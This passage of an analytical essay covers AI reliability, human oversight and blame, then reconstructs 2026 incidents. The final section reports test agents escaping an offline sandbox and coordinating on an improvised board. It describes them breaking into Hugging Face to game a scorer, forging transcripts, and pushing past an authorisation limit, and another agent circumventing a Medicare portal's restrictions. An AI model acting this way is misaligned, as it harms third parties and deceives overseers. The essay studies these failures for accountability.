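In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each of four open models 50 times on the same questions, together with varying batches of other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely words at each step. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, while roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 points.

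The probabilities that moved noticeably were between about 0.1 and 0.9. The logits shifted by similar amounts everywhere, but the softmax function passes on very little of a shift when one word is almost certain. When two words compete, a word with probability *p* changes by about

*p* × (1 − *p*) × the change in the gap between the two logits.

If the gap shifts by 0.04, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.01, while a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.0004. The changes grew with batch size. They were about the same on Nvidia and Huawei processors, and for versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion weights.

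At a temperature of zero, rounding can change a word only when the top two candidates are almost tied. Longer answers contain more near-ties, so they are more likely to differ between runs.

Rounding could affect our lender too, if it ran a neural network on a shared server. The applicant's score of 0.37 is probably far enough above the 0.30 cutoff that rounding wouldn't change the decision. But somebody who scored 0.3001 might get the loan or not depending on how many other people applied in the same minute. Storing numbers with more digits would make this rarer, but would take more memory.

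Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate how easily rounding could have changed an answer. If the insurer had logged these probabilities, it could show in a dispute whether the model gave "fraudulent" a much higher probability than the alternatives or only a slightly higher one, which nobody could tell from the finished text.

The batch explanation may not cover every case. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts 20 or 30 times at a temperature of zero. For GPT-4o mini, which ran on OpenAI's servers, the number of different answers averaged 24 per cent of the number of runs, or about five different answers in 20 runs. A perfectly consistent model would still score 5 per cent over 20 runs, because it would give one answer, so the 24 per cent doesn't mean, as Nicholson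 takes it to, that the model answers differently about a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a local processor, scored 9 per cent, or about two different answers in 20 runs. It handled one request at a time, so the batch size never changed, and something else must have varied. Nicholson lists possible causes in the hardware and software but didn't test which applied.

### What a replay needs

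Suppose a claimant disputes an assessment from last March, and a court asks the insurer to run it again. Besides software that always adds in the same order, the insurer would need

- the same weights, on the same type of processor and the same version of the software, because another version may round differently even if it is consistent with itself;
- the seed for the random choices, the temperature and any other sampling settings;
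- the full context, which includes the claim, the insurer's standing instructions to the model and any documents that the software looked up;
- for an AI agent, every response it received from its tools.

The insurer can't recreate the tool responses later. If an agent checked the claimant's policy in March and the policy lapsed in May, a database query after that would return a different response, which might lead to a different assessment. The replay has to give the agent the recorded responses. It must also prevent the agent from taking real actions, because the agent might otherwise pay the claim twice.

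The insurer depends on its supplier for the weights. If the supplier replaces the model in April and deletes the old one, nobody can repeat the March run, however good the insurer's records are. A seed that the insurer committed to in advance determines the output only if the arithmetic is also reproducible.

A log could show the court what the model wrote. A successful replay adds evidence that the log is genuine. It also lets an investigator change only the claimant's surname, keep the seed and everything else the same, and know that any difference in the assessment came from the surname. But that difference might mean little, because a misplaced comma could have changed the assessment just as much. She would still need many runs to find out whether the model systematically treats the surname as a reason for suspicion.

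### Rewording the question

A perfectly reproducible model can still be hard to predict, because a small change to the input may change the output. The insurer can rerun the model on a letter that begins "A pipe burst in my kitchen" as often as it likes without learning what the model would have written if the letter had begun "My kitchen pipe burst".

When Nicholson replaced a few words with synonyms or rephrased the prompt, still at a temperature of zero, the share of different answers rose from 24 to 57 per cent for GPT-4o mini and from 9 to 27 per cent for Llama. Rewording the prompt therefore changes the text of answers more often than rounding does. But these figures count any difference in wording, even between answers that mean the same thing, so they don't measure how often rewording would change a decision.

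Didenko and colleagues avoided that problem by asking 20 models to choose between two acceptable courses of action, and used the choices to measure cultural values. Changing how the scenarios were framed shifted the share of answers on one side by more than 20 per cent of the scale. Yet the models' ranking stayed much the same across roles, topics, languages and temperatures. A regulator could therefore use such a test to learn which of two models leans further in one direction, but would be unwise to treat either model's score as fixed.

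### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

For many decisions, whether a model gives the same answer each time matters more than its exact wording. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, with sampling switched on. They called a model sure of a question if it gave the same answer, right or wrong, at least nine times. The table shows four of their results on a test of general knowledge.

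| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Questions with a consistent answer | Questions where the most common answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 74% | 49% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 0.3 | 46.5% | 24% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.7 | 52.0% | 25% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7 | 80.5% | 96% | 81% |

(The last column adds together two of their categories. It counts a tie for the most common answer as right if the correct answer was one of those tied, so it is slightly generous.)

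Average accuracy hardly changed between repetitions, with a standard deviation over ten rounds of well under one percentage point for most of the models. But average accuracy doesn't show whether a model answers each question the same way every time. DeepSeek and Granite had similar averages, yet DeepSeek answered three times as many questions consistently as Granite.

Statisticians divide error into bias and variance. When a single model is run many times, variance is the part of the error that changes from one run to the next, while a mistake the model makes every time is closer to bias.

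Majority voting reduces variance but not bias. For the 8B Llama model, using the most common of ten answers instead of a single answer would have raised accuracy from 52 to about 60 per cent. For the 70B model, it would have made almost no difference, because 17 per cent of its answers were consistently wrong and only 2 per cent were inconsistently wrong.

Inconsistency can also warn users that an answer may be wrong. The 8B model got 93 per cent of the questions it answered consistently right, so a user could have trusted those answers and checked the rest, though the rest made up three-quarters of the questions. For the 70B model, the figure was 82 per cent, barely better than its overall accuracy. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. That seems right for multiple-choice questions, but it means that asking a larger model the same question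 again would tell an insurer very little about which answers are wrong.

Once someone has found it, a consistent mistake is easier to deal with than a random one. If the insurer's model always misreads claims about burst pipes, one good test will reveal the problem, and the insurer can send those claims to an employee. If the model instead misreads one claim in ten at random, it may pass a test on a claim today and fail on the same claim tomorrow.

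### Two agents that succeed nine times in ten

This difference matters more for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. Agent A fails the same tenth of the tasks every time and always completes the rest. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on each attempt, regardless of what happened before.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
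|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks with different results on two runs | 0% | 18% |
| Tasks completed at least once in eight runs | 90% | almost 100% |
| Tasks completed in all eight runs | 90% | 43% |

The last figure for agent B is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times. Running each task once can't distinguish the two agents, however many tasks there are, but running each task twice would begin to reveal the difference.

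The insurer would manage the two agents differently. It could find the tasks that agent A can't do and give them to people. Agent B has no such tasks, so the insurer might run it three times and take the majority answer, which would raise the success rate to 97 per cent. This only works if the agent proposes an action and waits, because a majority vote can't stop a claim from being paid if the agent already paid it on the first run.

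Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. One set of 165 tasks required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other had 26 tasks in a simulated airline's customer service, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. (It originally had 50, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.)

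They measured an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its five runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Agent A would score 1 on this measure, while agent B would often score less.

Consistency was low for all 15 models, so real agents have at least some of agent B's problem. Over the roughly two years of releases the models covered, a combined reliability score that included consistency rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the others, even though accuracy improved a good deal.

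The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often took them in a different order. An auditor might care about the order even when the result is the same. For example, an agent that refunds a customer before checking her identity has broken the rules, even though it took the same two actions as an agent that checked first.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to prevent variation from sampling. But the reasoning models don't let users set a temperature and ran with their default settings, so some of their inconsistency may come from ordinary sampling. Web pages can also change between runs. The experiment therefore measures the variation a user would see, without establishing how much of it an engineer could remove.

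Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, the opposite of what Pinhanez and colleagues found. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Multiple-choice questions allow much less of this variation, which may explain why the results differ.

The researchers also reworded each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Many agents did worse, though the newest models showed modest improvements. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, so changing "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan" could do more harm than a broken connection.

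Their measure of sensitivity to rewording may miss some of it. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 original tasks. If rewording makes it fail ten of those but solve ten it had failed before, its accuracy is still 80 per cent and it gets a perfect score, even though rewording changed the outcome of 20 tasks.

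### Whether an agent can tell when it will fail

The insurer could tolerate an unreliable agent if it warned before it failed. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They then checked whether this confidence was calibrated, so that, for example, tasks with a stated confidence of 80 per cent succeeded 80 per cent of the time. They also checked whether it discriminated, meaning that successful tasks tended to get higher confidence than failed ones.

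An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence showing which tasks are more likely to fail. Suppose agent B succeeds on nine tasks in ten and reports 90 per cent confidence on every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the insurer choose which tasks to check.

In the experiment, calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the web and file tasks, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

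A single score can hide this gap. Rabanser and colleagues measure overall predictability as 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure). Agent B, with its constant 90 per cent, would have a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. Its predictability would therefore be 0.91 out of 1, even though it never identified a failure. A regulator who set a minimum score would need a separate requirement for discrimination.

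Rabanser and colleagues recommend demanding more reliability from agents that act without a person's approval. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may still be useful if an employee reviews its work, but they think it may be unacceptable without that review. This distinction is sensible as long as the employee has time to review the work properly.

### A known rate and unknown runs

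The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In a separate review of 122 test runs, it found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the test in ten, or about 8 per cent.

A rate like that can easily mislead a careless tester. Someone who checked one of those runs at random would have had a 92 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even with ten independent runs at the same rate, they would have about a 43 per cent chance of missing the behaviour altogether.

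A company that knew the rate could take precautions without knowing which run would need them. It could limit what the agent can access, or require a person's approval before the agent changes anything outside its task.

But a rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. AISI's result for Astra may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, because a model can break rules less often across a wide range of tasks and still break them more often in one kind of situation. An operator needs the rate for situations like its own, measured on the version it will use with the safeguards it will have.

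Small numbers of runs make comparisons even harder. In AISI's review, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went wrong, and so did one of the 35 runs with Sol. Sol's observed failure rate was about 3 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to about 15 per cent.

The same caution applies to a record with no failures. An agent with a 1 per cent failure rate has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all of 300 independent test runs. An insurer whose agent passed all 300 could therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent. If the agent then handled 10,000 similar claims a month, it could fail on up to about 100 of them.

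## Experiments on how people predict models and assign blame

An insurer with an unreliable AI agent could have an employee approve each decision before paying anyone. Many accountability schemes put a person in charge in this way and hold them responsible for the result. This works only if the person can tell which outputs to doubt. Researchers have tested whether people can do so in experiments with several thousand participants, mostly recruited online and paid.

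### Guessing what a model can do

Anyone who tries a model on a few questions has to guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

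For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one question did not change any participant's confidence that it could answer the other. When people did revise their views, they often reasoned as they would about a person. Participants who saw a model solve a problem about household spending became more confident that it could do a piece of arithmetic. A person who could solve the first problem could surely do the second, but Llama 2 70B got only the first right.

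A model that is better on average can therefore be worse in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do arithmetic but no calculus. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. On a test with 100 questions of each kind, B gets 200 right and A gets 100. But a user who has seen A fail at calculus gives it only the arithmetic questions, and A gets them all right. A user who has seen B solve a multivariable problem assumes it can also do the easier kind, gives it all 300 questions and gets 100 wrong answers. B still gives 100 more right answers than A, so A is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, which may be true for an insurer deciding large claims.

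Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations would match each model's answers. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569 out of 1) for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. For users who would rely on it only if they were 99 per cent sure, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, the much smaller Alpaca. That gap is tiny, the expectations came from a program trained to imitate the participants, and the models are now old. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the reversal happens in real models, though the calculus example shows that it is possible.

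### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Reviewers usually see the answer they have to judge, which should make their task easier. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned and did not show to participants.

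Judged by the three models' own probabilities, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 75 to 78 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 59 or 60 per cent. The explanations mostly failed to convey the useful information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

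Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. Wording that matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", did help them spot mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting, after the experiment, the responses where the wording happened to match. But the participants' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, and an insurance employee who knows the policy terms might do better.

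Cautious wording also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, where a reviewer most needs a warning. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found in an experiment with 1,364 participants that people who saw a model's answers became more confident in their own, especially when they also saw how confident the model was.

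### Seeing how the model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a simple formula that added an amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the formula.

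People who saw a formula with only two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. The model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

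The effect appeared again in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In a fourth, it essentially disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. If so, our lender could have an employee record her own view of a file before she sees the score, which would take little extra work.

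These results are compatible with Cynthia Rudin's argument for readable models. The researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and noticed that it would overvalue bathrooms. An auditor with enough time could find the fault the same way, even if an employee working through a queue of files would miss it. But the formula has to be short. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what simple models would predict, and accuracy fell as the models required more operations.

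### Reading a language model's reasons

Language models have no short formula to show a reviewer, so newer experiments test their written reasoning instead. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed 800 people one scenario each, with a picture and text, along with a model's moral judgement and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted errors in most of the reasoning and asked participants whether it contained any.

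| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Some people report errors in sound reasoning, so fewer than 39.4 per cent noticed the missing step. If 15.5 per cent would have reported an error anyway, about 28 per cent of the others noticed it. Missing steps were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in unaltered model reasoning.

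Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to notice errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model. A person with a 50 per cent chance of reporting an error when the wording was neutral would have had about a 38 per cent chance when it was confident.

A real reviewer may do worse than these participants, who could compare the reasoning with the picture and knew from the question to look for errors. If a claimant's surname influenced an assessment but the assessment doesn't mention it, an employee reading the assessment has nothing to compare it with.

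Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasons help people judge answers they can't check. They showed 125 high-school graduates, in five groups of 25, a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. (The last column follows from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.)

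| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support when they conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides really help. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and led to the same overall accuracy as arguments on both sides, 60.4 per cent. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 per cent could easily be chance. It is clearer that no group did well, since guessing would have given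 50 per cent.

Reasons that a reviewer can check may be more useful. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

None of these experiments used trained overseers. Experts may catch more mistakes, or they may stop looking carefully after approving hundreds of correct outputs. The admissions officers who saw randomly chosen scores were professionals, but that experiment didn't measure whether they could find a model's mistakes.

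### The person nearest the machine

A reviewer who misses a mistake may end up in a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to a failure takes the blame and the system is protected. Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones* after studying well-known accidents and their media coverage. It refers to the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver in a crash. A column in The Observer gives three of her examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

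*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her account of how a pilot ends up in this position. The accident was caused mainly by how people and automation interacted, which no certification covers. The autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, so only the pilot was left to blame. The law can reinforce this blame. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) notes that American regulations make pilots legally responsible for a plane even while software is flying it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, and that the operator's failure to step in is the most obvious cause to onlookers.

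*Unsafe at any AUC* applies the idea to a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot. If the chatbot recommends a medicine that is unsafe for a patient and she doesn't notice, she gets the blame. Some nurses in that position really would be careless. A few famous accidents can show that people sometimes blame the wrong person, but not how often.

### How people divide blame

Researchers can study blame more systematically by giving people short stories and varying one detail at a time. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three such experiments with 1,153 participants in total. In the stories, an AI system either rejected a job applicant or classed a hospital patient as non-critical. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved.

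The system gave no reason, an ordinary reason (such as a lack of experience) or a discriminatory one (such as the applicant being a woman). Across the three experiments, ordinary reasons had no detectable effect on how much people blamed anyone. Developers of opaque systems got about as much blame as developers of systems that explained themselves, although some scholars have argued that explainable systems would make it easier to hold people responsible. The explanation was only a sentence, however, and an overseer who has to prove something may still need a better one.

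Discriminatory reasons mainly increased blame of the developer. In the hiring experiment, which had 209 participants, the type of reason accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in blame of the developer and 8 per cent for the user. The effects were smaller in the two medical experiments, which had 406 and 538 participants. In those experiments, a patient's death mainly increased blame of the hospital, accounting for 7 or 8 per cent of the variation after allowing for the other factors, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the developer and the system.

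How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense. This is slightly circular, because Lima and colleagues inferred those views from participants' explanations of their ratings, and someone who writes "the system is to blame" will naturally have given it a high rating. But people who blamed the machine didn't blame the developer any less, so there was no sign that developers could escape blame by blaming the machine.

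In the last experiment, some participants also read that the system had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer. Matthias thinks that nobody can fairly be blamed for what such a machine does. The statement had no significant effect on blame, but it also barely changed how autonomous the system seemed to participants. The experiment therefore can't show how people would assign blame if they believed that the developer had lost control.

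*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compared versions of a story with and without a developer. Among roughly 135 participants, adding the developer didn't significantly change how much they blamed the human or the AI. This suggests that people may not divide a fixed amount of blame among those involved, though a modest reduction in blame for the human or the AI might not be detectable in a sample this small.

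These results don't directly test the moral crumple zone, because the "user" in Lima and colleagues' stories was a company or a hospital. Participants never rated a nurse or recruiter who had approved the decision. A better test would vary how long a nurse had to check each case and see whether people blamed her less when she had only ten seconds.

Blame ratings also differ greatly from court verdicts. Participants read a few sentences with the facts already settled, and their answers harmed nobody, whereas a court has to establish the facts, hear the accused party and apply a legal standard. Lima and colleagues deliberately left "blame" undefined to capture ordinary intuitions, so one participant may have meant anger and another a duty to pay.

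The insurer can test its reviewer directly, rather than rely on experiments with strangers, by putting claims with known errors among her files and counting how many she catches. If she catches 40 per cent and the model makes 100 serious mistakes a month, she will miss about 60. If the insurer knows this and keeps her as its only safeguard, it should answer for those 60, unless other employees with the same files and time would have caught far more.

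## What the incidents of 2026 show about reconstructing behaviour

The insurer planted the errors, so it can count the ones its reviewer misses. Investigators of a real failure have no list of errors to check against, and have to work out what happened from whatever records people kept. In 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

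The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but many of them found one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to.

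Two accounts appeared on 26 August: an OpenAI technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and two of its employees wrote the investigation with an employee of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### Working out whose agents they were

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents in its own network. A day later, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Its records also contained the names of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used.

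This is strong evidence because the two companies kept their logs separately and the details matched. Establishing whose agents they were did not require explaining the models' behaviour.

Hugging Face could also establish much of what had happened on its own machines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently related to the tests. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that when the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safety limits blocked the work, so it used an open model. METR's team ran into similar filters at OpenAI and needed OpenAI to turn them off.

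### Counting the agents

The agents had turned an internal OpenAI service into a message board. OpenAI gave METR's team 1.2 million entries from it, along with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. A text search found the board's address in 1,196 of these transcripts, and METR puts the number of agents on the board at about 1,200. To check for missing agents, the team chose 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

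METR's other main figure, that about 700 agents joined the attack, depends more on judgement, because someone has to decide what counts as joining and some agents may have taken part only briefly. But an error of 50 either way would hardly matter to an overseer.

The exact order of events is less certain because the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

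### What the agents were after

The agents' motive, meaning only the aim that appears to have guided their actions, is harder to establish. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online, but METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

METR's figures come from 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. AI analysts read their transcripts and tagged every reason the agents had written for joining. The analysts tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When they had to choose a primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent.

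METR didn't have time to check these tags closely, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had given misleading answers.

The agents' actions support METR's interpretation better than the tags do. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the answers to their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

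OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, acknowledges that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the right answer, though it still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. Those agents no longer needed to steal the answer, but the search for solutions could still explain some of their later attacks, because an agent that expected the scorer to check its working might have wanted to copy someone else's.

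There is better evidence that very difficult tasks contributed, because it rests on counts. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. METR explains that many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

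This still doesn't show how much the impossible tasks mattered by themselves. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the board. Separating the causes would require running the agents again with one thing changed. OpenAI has done a little of this in later tests, where using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

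METR couldn't run such experiments on the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had encrypted it and restricted access. Securing a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it left the outside investigators with only the records.

### Records the agents could change

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to falsify them. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent made the record show one command while the computer ran another. All of these forgeries were small, obvious tests. METR admits that better forgeries would have been harder to find and that its search missed some cases.

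OpenAI's technical report claims that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. An overseer should ask which records each organisation means.

The message board has a similar weakness as evidence, because agents had administrator access to the system by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board only on the 20th. METR saw no agent succeed in deleting a message and thinks it unlikely that any did so on a scale that matters. If OpenAI had regularly published cryptographic commitments to its logs, nobody could have altered the earlier entries unnoticed.

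The agents showed little sign of falsifying their written reasoning, which makes it more useful to investigators. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the "target server, not HF infra". This is good evidence that the model had represented the limit and gone past it, even though experiments show that written reasoning can leave out causes. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it considered an action unauthorised, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

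It is harder to draw conclusions from what the agents didn't write. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. It also found little reasoning about hiding from people. Both results depend on AI searches that could have missed examples.

### What people at OpenAI knew

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack began on 11 July. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

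Agents then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response weren't aware of the board or of how significant the agents' communication was. Staff had read the records and identified a message board about a week earlier, but the information hadn't reached the people who needed it. The Ariane 5 project had a similar communication failure.

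Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in its report that some should have prompted an earlier response. This part of the report is useful for accountability because it describes people's decisions. But it singles out the on-call staff, who were closest to the problem, without identifying who set the rules they worked under or who left the company's reasoning monitors off during these tests.

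OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company has improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, so this doesn't show that the monitors it had in July would have done as well.

OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, which didn't cover the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of reasoning word for word. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. It says it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editing decisions.

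The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether OpenAI's remedies will work. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, but METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

A second case raised fewer technical questions. In June, OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the restrictions and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

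OpenAI discovered this only because it searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, taken mostly from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access began | 11 July | 19 June (18 June in UTC) |
| OpenAI identified its agents' involvement | 20 July | By 12 August |
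| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| How the organisation learned of the intrusion | Its own security team noticed | OpenAI's email |

OpenAI took nine days to tell Hugging Face and 83 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Its security team had documented the incident at least 29 days before OpenAI notified the agency. OpenAI sent that notice by email to an inbox meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email a day and a half later, took the portal offline on 15 September, and went through their own logs to check OpenAI's account. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

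Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, represented the company at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he opened with an apology and called the company's response "not good enough". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to appear. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports Kwon's explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

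The model's opacity had little to do with the delay. A company can tell a government that its agent opened files on a server long before it knows why the agent did so, so wanting more facts is a poor reason for waiting to tell it. Kwon conceded this when he said it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

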